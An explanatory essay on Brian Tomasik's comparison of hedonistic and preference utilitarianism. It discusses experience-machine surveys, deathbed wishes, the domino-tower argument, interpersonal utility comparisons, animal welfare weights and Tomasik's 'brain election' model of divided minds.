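# Brian Tomasik's "Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism"

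## The essay and the two theories it compares

Brian Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* is an essay on an old dispute among utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they do for everyone affected. They disagree about whether the good consists in how beings feel or in beings getting what they want. Tomasik wrote the essay in 2006, greatly expanded it in October 2013 and last updated it on 16 April 2017. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation he co-founded, hosts it on its website.

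Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist who writes mainly about how to reduce suffering, including that of wild animals. He is a moral anti-realist, meaning he thinks moral commitments rest on what people care about, not on moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone cares about.

### The two theories

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about the best balance of happiness over suffering, counting everyone's. Jeremy Bentham's original utilitarianism was hedonistic. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, counting everyone's and weighting them by strength. A being can have a preference without putting it into words, as when an animal in the rain would rather be warm and dry.

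Each theory rests on a claim about what makes a single life go well. For the hedonist, it is pleasure and the absence of pain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on the welfare of AI systems, describes the rival view as holding that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. The paper borrows the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet as ends in themselves and gets exactly that, with no episodes of sensory pleasure or pain. His life seems to go well, yet a tally of sensory pleasures would put it at zero. A hedonist can answer that calm contentment is also a pleasure, but then the word "pleasure" has to cover a very mixed range of experiences.

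Economists mostly work with preferences, because they can observe what people choose. Their standard tool comes from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, meaning options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a person's ranking of lotteries meets four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- Her ranking never runs in a circle.
- If she ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
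- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses her ranking of them.

Then she has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

Suppose Ana prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home, and is indifferent between the film for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the concert and a 30 percent chance of staying home. If home has utility 0 and the concert has utility 1, the film must have utility 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If home is 20 and the concert is 120, the film is 90, and her ranking of all gambles stays the same. In general, if *u* represents her preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Tomasik quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who compares changing the utility scale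 to switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which doesn't change how warm a room is.

So Ana's 0.7 need not be an amount of happiness, although the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that such a function does measure happiness in Bentham's sense once one allows for people's finite sensibility. The number also doesn't show whether the film means more to Ana than to her neighbour. To add up satisfaction across people, a preference utilitarian needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about whether one being's gain is larger than another's loss, which the theorem doesn't provide.

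Most versions of preference utilitarianism count idealized preferences rather than every wish as it stands. An idealized preference is what a being would want if it knew more, reflected better and had more experience. For example, a man may believe that he wants lower taxes when he would be better off in a society with higher ones. Tomasik also describes a boy who wants to become a paleontologist but later takes up other work. The grown man plausibly doesn't wrong his younger self, because the boy was mostly predicting what he would enjoy, and his idealized preference, to do what makes him happy, never changed. In a footnote, Tomasik admits some sympathy for the opposite verdict. Different ways of idealizing can give very different results, and none is the single correct one. Tomasik finds this troubling but would still rather choose some plausible procedure than not idealize at all.

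If every wish turned out, once idealized, to be a wish for happiness, the two theories would give the same advice.

### The experience machine

In ordinary life the two theories nearly coincide. Tomasik guesses that his own selfish preferences match his selfish hedonic desires about 90 percent of the time. As examples of cases where they differ, he gives people who would decline a blissful experience machine, a person who prefers to stay cantankerous rather than become more cheerful, and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Of these, philosophers have debated and tested the experience machine.

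The experience machine is an imaginary device from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime of this. Many philosophers took the refusal as a decisive argument against hedonism about well-being, since a person for whom only feelings mattered would have no reason to refuse.

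That argument works only if people refuse because they value reality. They might instead refuse because the machine would take them out of the life they have. Psychologists call an irrational preference for things as they are "status quo bias." Dan Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey. Only about one in ten accepted an offer to swap for free.

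In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's story by asking undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent of the students who were told nothing about their real life chose reality, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really in a maximum security prison and 50 percent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the prison figure represents three people.

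The Monaco answers are surprising because half the students chose to stay in the machine, even though leaving would have brought reality and presumably more pleasure. De Brigard concluded that people hold on to the life they know, virtual or not. De Brigard (2025) repeats this argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds risk aversion as another cause.

De Brigard had not tested Nozick's original story on any of his groups. Weijers did so in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of 79 first-year students (84 percent) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 percent of those who chose reality gave reasons that ignored a stipulation of the story, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

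Weijers then rewrote the story to remove as many distractions as possible. In the final version, the students advise a stranger named Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. This time about 55 percent chose the machine, a shift of about 40 percentage points from Nozick's version. Weijers later attributed 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to deciding for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past evenly. Only the last change isolates status quo bias. Deciding for a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to their own lives, so the bias could explain anything from under a third of the shift to a little over half.

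Boris's real life was also much duller than his life in the machine, which makes the result harder to interpret. Richard Rowland points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that a person can value reality and still give it up for a large gain in pleasure. De Brigard's figures also fit that reading, since far more people preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland made Boris's two lives equally happy and put the choice to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Seventy-three chose the real life. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

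The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this study because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh. Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the boxes. The encyclopedia's better objection is that people give up nothing by choosing the real life in this version, so even someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case they are wrong. Rowland's survey is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but we can learn little from it about how much.

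People who refuse to enter an experience machine may care more about other people than about reality as such. Weijers asked 140 American adults whether they would enter a machine that offered more enjoyment and simulated versions of everyone they liked, and 58 percent said no. He told another 101 that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and only 32 percent said no. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, takes this to mean that people above all want their existing relationships to continue, in simulation if necessary. Basil Smith had argued in 2011 that wanting to keep particular people and places is a rational attachment to things of value, which would mean that much of what looked like status quo bias is not a bias.

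In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Eden Lin (2015) holds that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out. The surveys fit that position better than either the old confidence or De Brigard's dismissal. They also matter to how a preference utilitarian idealizes preferences. If a woman refuses the machine only out of status quo bias, she might accept after better reflection, and her idealized preference would then match the hedonist's advice. If she refuses because she loves her actual friends, reflection need not change her mind. People who would gladly plug in are a problem for the preference view because it implies that they would live well in the tank, which most people find hard to believe.

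### Preferences about the outside world

A wish for real friends is a wish about the world, and it can go unfulfilled without the person ever noticing. Tomasik gives a more everyday example in which you see a friend's diary, marked private, while she is in the shower. You are certain that nobody would ever find out if you read it. A hedonistic utilitarian who judges each act separately might allow it, so long as it did no damage to the friendship or to your later behaviour. One who judges by general rules can object that people who do such things tend to cause harm. A preference utilitarian who counts wishes about the outside world can object more simply that your friend wanted the diary to stay unread. Tomasik pictures these wishes as invisible strings that we break when the person is not there to see.

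The deathbed wish is a harder case. A grandfather tells only you that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, some of the money will legally come to you, and you would give it to important charities. Both theories give practical reasons to speak up, since lying usually turns out badly and people are better off in a society that honours dying wishes. Apart from those reasons, the hedonistic utilitarian has no objection to your silence, because a dead man feels nothing. The preference utilitarian can still object that the grandfather's wish was about where the money went, and that your silence frustrates it. But preference utilitarianism doesn't necessarily require you to report the wish, because the people the charities would help have preferences too.

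Tomasik finds it very counterintuitive that a person's preferences can be violated after death. But he wants his own wishes about the world to actually come true, and would rather reduce suffering than be fooled into thinking he had. He leans towards treating other people's wishes the same way, though he is not completely sure. The same reasoning supports Peter Singer's argument that killing an unsuspecting person is wrong because the person wanted to go on living. Singer did not extend this argument to animals that have no sense of themselves over time. Tomasik wonders why not, given that he counts implicit preferences elsewhere, and notes that this question casts doubt on his own past view that killing animals painlessly was not wrong.

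Counting wishes about the world risks double counting. If ten friends want a sick woman to recover, her recovery satisfies eleven preferences, while the recovery of an equally sick man without friends satisfies only his own. Tomasik considers an extreme case where everyone cares about everyone, so that helping a person would be good mainly because it satisfied other people's wishes. He suspects that this seems weird because it does not describe the actual world, where most people devote a large part of their "caring budget" to themselves. That makes the distortion smaller, but the friendless man's recovery still counts for less.

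It is also unclear how many preferences a person has. Most people would prefer not to dangle upside down from an elephant's trunk, but almost no one ever thinks about it. A hedonist avoids this problem by counting feelings only when someone has them. Tomasik considers limiting preferences in a similar way, by counting only wishes about one's present state, and only while one is thinking about them. He rejects this limit because being wrong about whether one had reduced suffering would then not be a harm in itself.

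### Where Tomasik and Singer end up

Tomasik reports strong intuitions on both sides but writes that he "may side more with idealized-preference utilitarianism". He explains how he came to lean that way in a section called "My personal take". He wrote that section in 2013 and marks it as somewhat out of date, so it is a better guide to his reasons then than to his present view.

Tomasik started with a strong instinct for hedonism. When people turned down the experience machine, he first thought they were misjudging the trade-off. He felt the same when the philosopher Toby Ord said he would accept a day of torture for ten years of happy life. As a negative utilitarian, Tomasik gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and he would vehemently refuse that trade. But he came to think he might let someone else accept it after careful deliberation, perhaps including a taste of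 the torture, because other people may be wired differently. The preference view also seemed to him more elegant and less arbitrary. It offered a way to settle conflicts between people with different goals, and it fit the Golden Rule. He finds this view emotionally harder to hold, since he has to put his own empathy aside and treat the other person as a black box that arrives at a decision.

Singer, once a prominent preference utilitarian, moved the other way. Tomasik cites an episode of the podcast *Rationally Speaking* in which Singer says he is now closer to the hedonism of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, because he thinks only consciously experienced events matter. He takes experience to include more than raw pleasure and pain, however. In 2014, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published a reply to the experience machine. They argue that people who favour a real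 life over an unreal one that feels exactly the same are responding to the good that a real life does for others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their preference would then be a moral judgement, not a judgement about what is good for the person living the life.

If Singer is right that only experienced events matter, then reading the friend's diary and ignoring the grandfather's wish do not in themselves wrong either person, because neither ever experiences the breach. Tomasik instead starts from the view that morality is "about what other people (and organisms in general) want".

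## The domino-tower case: adding up what everyone wants

Tomasik supports this starting point by imagining three universes. The first contains only stars and desolate planets. Nobody there cares about anything, so nothing seems to matter. The second contains one organism, Chris, who thinks the only thing that matters is his ethical duty to build domino towers. Since no other ethical principle exists in that universe, it is right in a "quasi-universal sense" for Chris to stack dominoes. In the third, Chris is joined by Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers and who holds her view twice as strongly as he holds his. Her belief in some sense "exists" twice as much, so it deserves twice the consideration, and it is best if no tower is built. The same reasoning, applied to any finite number of organisms with finitely strong views, leads to preference utilitarianism.

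A hedonist would ask instead how Chris and Dorothy feel, and would let Chris build his tower if Dorothy would never learn of it. A preference utilitarian would still object, as with the friend's diary.

### From one view to a sum

The American philosopher William James went through almost the same steps in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891). He argued that nothing is good or bad in a world without sentient life. A single thinker in a "moral solitude" makes things good by feeling them to be good, and no outside standard could show him to be mistaken. But James sees a problem when he adds a second thinker. If the two ignore each other, nothing in their world makes one opinion more correct than the other. Their world has twice as much ethics as before, but no single point of view from which to judge.

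To get from there to a sum, James adds the premise that every demand creates an obligation simply because someone makes it. He challenges the reader to say why even the slightest demand of the weakest creature should go unmet, unless another creature demands the opposite. Since we can't meet all demands at once, the best act is the one that leaves the least dissatisfaction overall.

Without a premise like that, the domino argument establishes little. The empty universe shows at most that nothing matters unless there is someone for it to matter to. A hedonist can accept this and say that what matters in the second universe is whether Chris is happy. A moral realist can say that Chris is wrong about dominoes, just as the only inhabitant of a universe could be wrong about its age. Even if we grant that Chris's view is all the ethics there is in his universe, that gives us only "right according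 to Chris." Dorothy's arrival adds "right according to Dorothy," and neither of them is asking for a compromise. The principle that each view should count in proportion to its strength is a third ethical view, which nobody in that universe holds. James acknowledges this when he writes that the philosopher who insists on a single system "adds his own peculiar ideal to the confusion."

Tomasik doesn't think that adding up preferences is an objective moral requirement either. He ends his essay with a conversation from December 2013, in which a friend says he once thought we should do whatever people collectively believe we should do, but gave up the idea because moral realism didn't make sense to him. Tomasik replies that his own position isn't moral realism but is more like "being nice." The argument for adding up preferences then depends on whether satisfying people's preferences is the nicest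 way to treat them.

### The Golden Rule

Tomasik argues for preference utilitarianism by starting from how he would want others to treat him. An agent that set out to make him as happy as possible would erase his concern for suffering and fill him with drugs. He would much rather the agent did what he cares about most. Treating others the same way means giving them what they want, so he describes preference utilitarianism as basically the Golden Rule.

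After the conversation with his friend, Tomasik noticed that the Golden Rule already assumes preferences are what count, since doing unto others as you *would have them* do unto you means treating them as you would prefer to be treated. He concedes that this makes his argument "slightly circular." A hedonist could instead adopt the rule of changing other people's hedonic well-being in the way that would increase your own, which Tomasik shortens to "Improve others' hedonic well-being." He still thinks the preference version is simpler and more general, because it covers other people's preferences whatever they are about, while the hedonic version specifies in advance what everyone should get.

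"Slightly" seems too generous. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern*, describes what he calls the Cherry Pie Problem. If you love cherry pie and your guest loathes it, following the Golden Rule literally means serving cherry pie. To avoid this, you have to imagine having your guest's tastes, and then it is easier just to give people the dessert they prefer. But giving people what they prefer is already the preference view, so the Golden Rule is no longer an argument for that view. Imagining yourself in another's place may not work at all with animals, since there may be no fact about which treat you would want if you were a show poodle.

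Schwitzgebel finds more promise in an idea from the ancient Confucian philosopher Mengzi, who advised people to start with the concern they already feel for those close to them and extend it to others who are relevantly similar. This approach doesn't favour either hedonistic or preference utilitarianism, because most parents want their children to be happy and also to get what they want, and they don't always give the children's wishes priority.

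### Carlsmith's dilemma

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that anyone who wants to help others impartially faces a dilemma, particularly if they are a moral anti-realist like Tomasik. They can either give people what those people would want after idealized reflection or give them something else.

An altruist might instead give people something other than what they want. Carlsmith imagines that someone wants to do him a kindness and can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5 percent the chance that humanity one day creates a Utopia, which he would never see. He wants the second, and would be very annoyed to get the cruise. In another example, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. An altruist can give them five units of pleasure each or give nine units to Sally alone. A hedonistic altruist gives them five each, since ten is more than nine.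 Sally and Bob would both rather Sally got the nine, even after any amount of reflection, so only the altruist prefers the outcome. A moral realist could at least claim to know what is truly good for them, but someone who denies that there are such truths has simply decided to give people pleasure. Carlsmith compares him to Johnny Appleseed offering apple trees to farmers who would rather have cherry trees.

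Suppose the altruist gives everyone what they would want. Distant star systems might contain vast numbers of agents that want only paperclips and will never find out what happens on Earth. If there are enough of them, the altruist would have to build paperclip factories instead of saving human lives or preventing animal suffering. If a machine kept turning out agents with randomly selected goals, he would have to keep remaking the world to suit them. And if enough sadists wanted there to be suffering in a patch of desert they would never see, he would have to cause it. He could refuse to count the sadists' preferences, but then he would be imposing his own will again.

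Carlsmith thinks imposing one's will to some extent is less bad than serving the combined will of all agents, which he thinks would be too alien and arbitrary, and sometimes too terrible. If a man far away desperately wanted someone to add a tennis ball to a box the man would never see, Carlsmith would be happy to add it. But he isn't prepared to sacrifice joy and beauty to whichever goals happen to be most common. He also thinks imposing one's will is milder than it sounds, because an altruist doesn't have to force anything on anyone. The altruist can choose gifts from people's wish lists without following their order, and can help somebody else if a person wants nothing the altruist is willing to give. Most people want help with staying alive and avoiding pain, so the conflict seldom arises among humans.

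Tomasik comes close to this in practice. He tells his friend that he might give 25 percent of his effort to the thoroughgoing preference view and the rest to what he himself wants.

### How to measure "twice as strongly"

Whether the sadists outweigh their victim depends on how we measure the strength of a preference, and so does whether Chris should build the domino tower. Suppose the tower is worth +1 to Chris and -2 to Dorothy, and its absence is worth 0 to both. The sum with the tower is 1 - 2 = -1, so Chris shouldn't build it. But the scale of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary, so we can multiply Chris's numbers by 3 without changing what either person wants. The sum then becomes 3 - 2 = +1, and he should build it.

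If we multiply Chris's numbers by *c* and Dorothy's by *d*, the total is higher with the tower whenever *c* is more than twice *d*. Adding a constant to either scale doesn't affect which total is higher, because it changes the totals with and without the tower equally. So a utilitarian needs to know only how a unit on Chris's scale compares with a unit on Dorothy's, not whether Chris is better off than Dorothy.

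One way to find out would be to use something they both want as a yardstick. Suppose Chris would give up two apples for a tower and Dorothy would give up four to prevent one. Measured in apples, she cares twice as much. But if Chris would also give up three hours of sleep for the tower, and Dorothy only one hour to prevent it, then he cares three times as much measured in sleep. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, develop a general theory of such yardsticks, which can be abstract ways of changing an outcome as well as physical goods. They treat people's utilities as comparable when a single unit measures all of them. When several units would work, they generally lead to different rankings of what is best for society, and we need further economic or moral considerations to choose between them. Chris and Dorothy don't have even one such unit, since their goals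 are directly opposed and there is nothing they both want more of.

Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that if we take the preference view literally, we can compare people's utilities only by giving everyone a 1 at the top of their ranking of possible outcomes and a 0 at the bottom. If two people are both at the bottom, neither has any preferences satisfied, and we can't say that one is lower without bringing in some other idea of welfare. (This works only if people's utilities have upper and lower limits. Otherwise, Hausman thinks comparison is impossible.) On this scale, the tower is worth 1 to Chris and its absence is worth 1 to Dorothy, so the two tie, and we can't say that Dorothy cares twice as much.

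Tomasik gives an example that makes this scale hard to accept. One agent has only two possible lives, one in which it eats 62 cookies and one in which it eats 63, and it prefers 63. Another agent will either have a fulfilling life or endure many days of torture and then death. If we put both on a scale from 0 to 100, the extra cookie matters as much as escaping the torture. Tomasik would therefore weight preferences by their intensity when judging what is good in itself. For strategic calculations he would use each agent's own utility function, because bargaining power doesn't depend on how intensely anyone feels.

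Hausman would agree that the zero-one scale gives the wrong answers. He concludes that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences. Ruth Weintraub replies in a critical note that his arguments for the zero-one scale fail. She adds that if a theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, other plausible theories may fail that test too.

But Tomasik's solution is a problem for the preference view, because it relies on the intensity of *feelings*, which is what the hedonist counts. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why a preference theorist might have to rely on the hedonist's measure. A hedonist can compare two people by how similar their brain states are, while a preference theorist has only a separate ranking for each person and no obvious way to connect them.

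The economist John Harsanyi tried to put different people's preferences on one scale by using preferences about being other people. Suppose Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. We could ask whether someone would rather be Makena, with her tastes, eating meat, or Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. A full ranking of such options would provide the scale. Greaves and Lederman accept that such preferences make sense but don't think they solve the problem. Depending on the details, the resulting theory conflicts with what people prefer for their own lives, leaves a huge number of comparisons unsettled, or makes the link between preferences and well-being implausibly holistic and ungrounded.

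The hedonist's position is better but still has problems. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a common unit. This assumes that one person's smallest perceptible increase is worth as much as another's. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, argues that even when utility means a felt state, no evidence from people's behaviour or other outward signs can settle how their scales compare. He likens this to translation, where rival schemes can fit everything speakers say and linguistic convention settles which one we use. Similarly, we can settle comparisons of utility by giving certain states moral significance or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. On List's account, both theories need a decision that the facts can't settle,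 though the hedonist has a more natural subject for that decision.

### Power, equality and the veil of ignorance

Economists can avoid some of these comparisons by looking for Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. In a *potential* Pareto improvement, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Tomasik imagines a billionaire without empathy who walks past a homeless girl in the cold. Most of us want him to buy her a coat, but this would be neither kind of improvement, since he would lose a little money that he would rather keep and she could not pay him back.

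If we measure the strength of preferences by what people will pay, rich people's preferences count most. Greaves and Lederman point out that the test of potential improvement also relies on a hidden comparison, because it in effect treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone. Tomasik also considers weighting people by their bargaining power. That would spare us from deciding whose preferences count and by how much, because the bargaining would settle it. If Chris had all the dominoes and Dorothy had no way of stopping him, the tower would go up. But animals, babies and future generations would then count only as far as someone powerful cared about them, so Tomasik rejects this approach.

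Equal weighting causes a different problem, as Tomasik's example of wilderness shows. He thinks reducing the plant growth that feeds ecosystems would probably be good for wild animals in the long run, leaving aside any effects on global stability, because fewer would live and suffer. Conservationists believe the value of nature outweighs the animals' pain. If only humans count, the two sides might compromise. If we also count every animal that a predator eats alive, the conservationists' wishes become negligible and the total is strongly against wilderness.

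Conservationists can object that this way of settling the dispute is biased in Tomasik's favour. The objection has some force, because a decision to count animals equally already settles most of what the two sides disagree about. But so does a decision to leave them out, and it is hard to see what a neutral choice of whose preferences to count would look like. Conservationists might also claim that nature itself prefers to be left alone, strongly enough to outweigh the suffering of quintillions of animals, but this is hard to take seriously. The animals' preferences also don't all support one side, since they want food, mates and another day of life as well as an escape from predators, and a fair count would have to include all of these.

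Philosophers often defend equal weights with a "veil of ignorance." You imagine that you will become someone, without knowing whom, and choose the world that gives you the best prospects. If you are equally likely to be Chris or Dorothy, the tower has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (-2) = -½, and you would vote against it. But Tomasik asks why the chances should be equal, since they could just as well depend on brain size or power. With a three-quarters chance of being Chris, the expected value is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (-2) = +¼, and you would vote for the tower. The probabilities play the same role as the moral weights. You would also need to know who counts as an agent and how Chris's +1 compares with Dorothy's -2. Tomasik concludes that the veil provides no answers, although it somewhat strengthens our egalitarian intuitions.

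### What the choice of theory does to animals' weights

The Moral Weight Project, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates an animal's "welfare range," the difference between the best and worst its life can be for it at a given time. The project assumes hedonism. In a post explaining that choice, Bob Fischer argues that a different theory of welfare would probably change the estimated differences between humans and other animals by less than a factor of 10.

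Fischer compares hedonism with an objective list theory, on which friendship, knowledge and other things are good for us whether or not we enjoy them. He asks us to imagine Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical agony but has all these other goods. Suppose pleasure and pain can move Tim's welfare between +100 and -100, a range of 200. If his life is still bad on balance, the other goods must be worth less than 100, so including them makes his range at most 1.5 times as large. But torture might also take away half of those goods, such as his autonomy. If the remaining half are worth less than 100, all of them together are worth less than 200, and the limit rises to 2 times. There may also be bad things other than pain, such as being violated. If these are as bad as the goods are good, Tim's welfare could run from -300 to +300, three times the original range. Rethink Priorities then raises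 the figure to 10 to be cautious.

The result depends heavily on our reaction to Tim. A commenter on the post thought the example set extraordinary pain against rather ordinary goods. He or she proposed a polar explorer who has frostbite but is fulfilling a promise to his grandfather, surrounded by his oldest friends, with his wedding ahead of him. The commenter found it plausible that this man's life is going well even at that moment. Fischer agreed that such goods can outweigh a lot of pain, but he became less convinced the worse he imagined the pain. He also reported that some committed objective list theorists think even Tim's life is well worth living.

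The limit may not hold for preference theories. Fischer chose the objective list theory because he expected it to produce the largest differences between species of any plausible theory, and he never works through a preference theory. On Hausman's zero-one scale, every creature with preferences would have the same range. If a chicken's range is a thousandth of a human's on the hedonist's estimate, moving to that scale would multiply the chicken's relative weight by a thousand. Weighting preferences by intensity could make the change much smaller, but only because we would again be measuring something close to what the hedonist measures.

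## The pig that wants to be tortured: which parts of a mind count

Chris and Dorothy disagree with each other, but neither has any inner conflict. Tomasik also asks what we should do when one mind is divided. His hardest example is an imaginary pig whose single overriding desire is to be brutally tortured. The pig knows what torture is like, and its desire only grows stronger as the torture goes on. It gets no great pleasure from the torture and still wants more of it while in agony.

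The pig's wish to be tortured is a perverse preference, a stable desire for something that feels terrible to the one who has it. A preference utilitarian seems to have a reason to torture the pig, while a hedonist can leave it alone.

Preference utilitarians have good answers to more ordinary bad choices, but those answers don't work for the pig. Someone who has unprotected sex with a stranger may risk HIV for quick relief. Tomasik replies that the person's future selves also have preferences, including a strong one not to live with AIDS. But the pig's future selves want the torture even more than its present self does. Better information might change the mind of a man who is wrong about taxes, but the pig already knows what it is asking for. A drug addict who craves another hit may wish he had no such craving, and that wish can outweigh the craving, but the pig has no wish to be rid of its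 desire.

Tomasik thinks most preferences that look perverse just haven't been idealized. But the pig already has the relevant experience and still wants to be tortured. If we insisted that it would give up this desire with good enough reflection, and kept adjusting the idealization until it did, we would be choosing the procedure to get the answer we wanted.

### Brain elections

Tomasik's own answer starts from the brain having many parts, which often push in different directions. Late at night, some neurons push toward sleep and others toward staying up to reply to a comment online. He pictures the decision as an election that the larger coalition wins. If the vote is 55 percent for replying and 45 percent for sleeping, the net preference for replying is only 10 percent. Counting this as one weak preference or as two strong ones that mostly cancel out gives the same result.

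The size of the electorate matters too. When your hand is in scalding water, a great many neurons send strong signals to pull it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 votes on whether you stay up to reply to the comment split 550 to 450, for a net of 100, and that 100,000 votes on whether to pull your hand out split 98,000 to 2,000, for a net of 96,000. If all the votes are equally strong, pulling your hand out matters 960 times as much as replying to the comment. The wider percentage margin accounts for a factor of 9.6, and the larger electorate accounts for a factor of 100.

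If the winning side gets a share *p* of *N* votes, the preference has a weight of *N*(2*p* − 1). A close vote can therefore outweigh a unanimous one if its electorate is large enough. With 100,000 voters, a 55 to 45 percent split gives 10,000 net votes, ten times as many as a unanimous electorate of 1,000.

Real brains aren't divided into parts with equal votes, so we have to choose how to weight the parts. If we count neurons, a brain that does the same job with twice as many neurons gets twice the weight, which seems arbitrary. If we count the strength of signals instead, we need a common unit for them. Weighing parts of one mind against each other thus raises the same problem as interpersonal comparison.

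### When the signal is reversed

In these examples, we would reach the same verdict by counting the votes or by watching what the person does, because the action follows from the votes. Tomasik then imagines an artificial mind in which the emotional centre's message changes sign on its way to the motivational centre. Suppose 95 of 100 votes are for making the pain stop (the number is again invented). The motivational centre receives 95 votes for making it continue, so the mind seeks out more pain. We would infer a net preference of 90 percent for suffering from the mind's behaviour, but a net preference of 90 percent against it if we counted the votes before the reversal.

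Tomasik calls this a "rigged election" and would side with the voters, so he thinks the suffering should stop. He thinks preference utilitarianism probably wouldn't endorse torturing the pig either, but that this depends on which parts of its brain have preferences and how robust the system that desires torture is.

But how do we know that the original message was negative? If a signal is negative only because it makes a creature avoid things, reversing its effect might make it positive. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik concedes that for very simple learning agents it isn't clear which experiences are positive and which are negative. A complex, humanlike mind provides more evidence, such as stress hormones, traumatic memories, screaming and the thought "This is awful!" If all of these still accompany the pain in the artificial mind, it is reasonable to conclude that the mind is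 suffering and that its behaviour is misleading. If the reversal changed them too, there would be little reason to call the experience suffering.

The pig is a harder case than the artificial mind because its desire may not come from a wiring fault. Part of its brain may really want the torture. Tomasik accepts that non-hedonic parts of a brain sometimes override hedonic ones in real animals, and that we might side with them if they seem to be genuine voters and not "voter fraud." He gives no test for telling the two apart. We can't dismiss the pig's desire merely because it overrides pain, since we would then also have to dismiss the monk's desire to fast for two weeks. The brain election therefore gives a clear answer about the artificial mind, but to apply it to the pig we would first need to find out whether the part that wants the torture is a genuine voter.

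### The kick in the knee

Counting the preferences of a person's neurons could also justify overruling the person. Tomasik tests this with a trade in which you accept a kick in the knee for a trip to an amusement park. Suppose your neurons would on the whole accept the trade, but you refuse. His intuition is that nobody should force you, although he feels sorry for the powerless neurons that miss out on the rides. Now suppose you want to make the trade, but your neurons would dislike the kick more than they would like the rides. He is more inclined to say that you should not be allowed to accept.

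| | You refuse, your neurons accept | You accept, your neurons oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Respect your choice | No kick | Kick |
| Follow the neural vote | Kick | No kick |
| Tomasik's inclination | No kick | No kick |

Neither simple rule gives both of his verdicts. One principle that does is a double veto, which requires both the person and the neural majority to agree to a painful experience. Tomasik doesn't state it in the essay, but on Reducing Suffering he has since defended a similar view, which always puts preferences against having some experiences ahead of preferences for having them.

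As a strict rule, the double veto would forbid too much. It would stop the monk's fast if his hunger outweighed all the benefits to his neurons, however sincerely he wanted to continue. Tomasik's wording about the second case is tentative, which suggests he would give objections extra weight without always treating them as decisive.

He also gives two practical warnings against overriding people. We may be worse than the person at judging what is going on in their brain, and even if we were better, such control would breed resentment and invite abuse by authoritarian leaders. He agrees with a commenter on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, that we should err on the side of freedom in most cases. We can also nudge people towards better choices without removing any options. These warnings are good reasons not to police people's choices, but they don't settle which choice would be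 better for the person.

A hedonist can answer the Golden Rule by pointing out that the brain is divided. If we should treat others as they want to be treated, we have to ask which part of them we mean. The part that controls speech and action may have overruled the others, but Tomasik thinks we should still care somewhat about them. He would also give more weight to the brain's response during an experience than to the person's prediction or memory of it, since people often misjudge what they will like.

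### Are feelings a kind of preference?

The neural vote looks like a compromise between the two theories, because it mainly counts the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and pain. This makes sense only if those parts can have preferences. Tomasik supports the idea with pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Such pain doesn't seem very bad to him, so he infers that the desire for pain to stop, which may be only implicit, is an important part of what makes pain bad.

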